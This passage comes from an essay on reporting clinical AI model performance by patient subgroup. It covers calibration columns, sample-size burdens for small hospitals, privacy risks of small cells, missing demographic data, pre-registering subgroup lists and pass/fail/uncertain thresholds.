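| Period: first six months | | | | | | |
| Period: latest six months | | | | | | |
| Users: clinicians without the model | | | | | | |
| Users: clinicians with the model | | | | | | |

The last column is a simple check of calibration. A value of 1.2 means that the model predicted 20% more cases than occurred. The hospital should also keep a calibration plot for each large group, because errors can cancel within a row.

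In the two user rows, sensitivity and PPV describe the clinicians' decisions instead of the model's alerts, and the calibration column stays empty. Filling in these rows requires a comparison, for example with patients whose alerts are hidden at random. If no comparison is possible, the report should say that nobody has measured the model's effect on clinicians.

The Stanford team's validation of its deterioration alert would fill in only the top row, with intervals of roughly 14% to 27% for both sensitivity and positive predictive value.

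### Practical objections

The work required is a serious problem for small hospitals. Walston and colleagues calculate that estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 cases in each group. If 10% of patients have the disease, comparing men and women would take about 2,800 patients. Small hospitals could share the work of analysis by pooling their counts, and a vendor could run the same query for all its customers, but staff would still have to confirm the outcomes. A small hospital might reasonably start with only the rows for all patients and for each period.

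Detailed tables can also threaten privacy. If a report on 1,000 patients leaves one ethnic group's row blank and the other rows add up to 997, a reader can work out that the group has three people, and staff may be able to guess who they are. The hospital should instead merge that group with another or leave out the exact totals. This loses little information because a sensitivity based on three patients would be meaningless.

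Many hospitals don't have the demographic data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* attributes this to the work of collecting it and to privacy concerns, and proposes using algorithms to find badly served groups without labels. However, its results show that such a group can be little more than a collection of the model's positive predictions. Hospitals can more easily begin with what they already record, such as the ward, the scanner and the route of admission. These can matter more than demographics, as type of visit did for the sepsis model. Patients with missing data should have their own row, since a model may do worse for them too.

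A longer report also gives developers more room to choose flattering groups. A model that performs badly in intensive care can look fair if the report covers only age and sex. The best protection is to publish the list of groups before anyone sees the results, then report a result for every group or mark it "too few cases". TRIPOD+AI already includes an item on where readers can find the study protocol. Groups that an auditor discovers later belong in a separate table until someone has confirmed the findings on new patients.

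The last worry is that busy readers will ignore a page of figures, or be reassured by figures they don't understand. Lui and Wang suggest that dense technical documents may look complete but leave questions about fairness hard to raise, though they present this as an untested hypothesis.

A hospital can make the table easier to read by choosing a minimum for each measure in advance and classifying each group by whether it meets that minimum. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 70%. A group passes if its whole confidence interval is above 70% and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes 70%, as it often will for a small group, the hospital should mark the group "uncertain". The front page then needs to list only the groups that failed or are uncertain, with the full table behind it.
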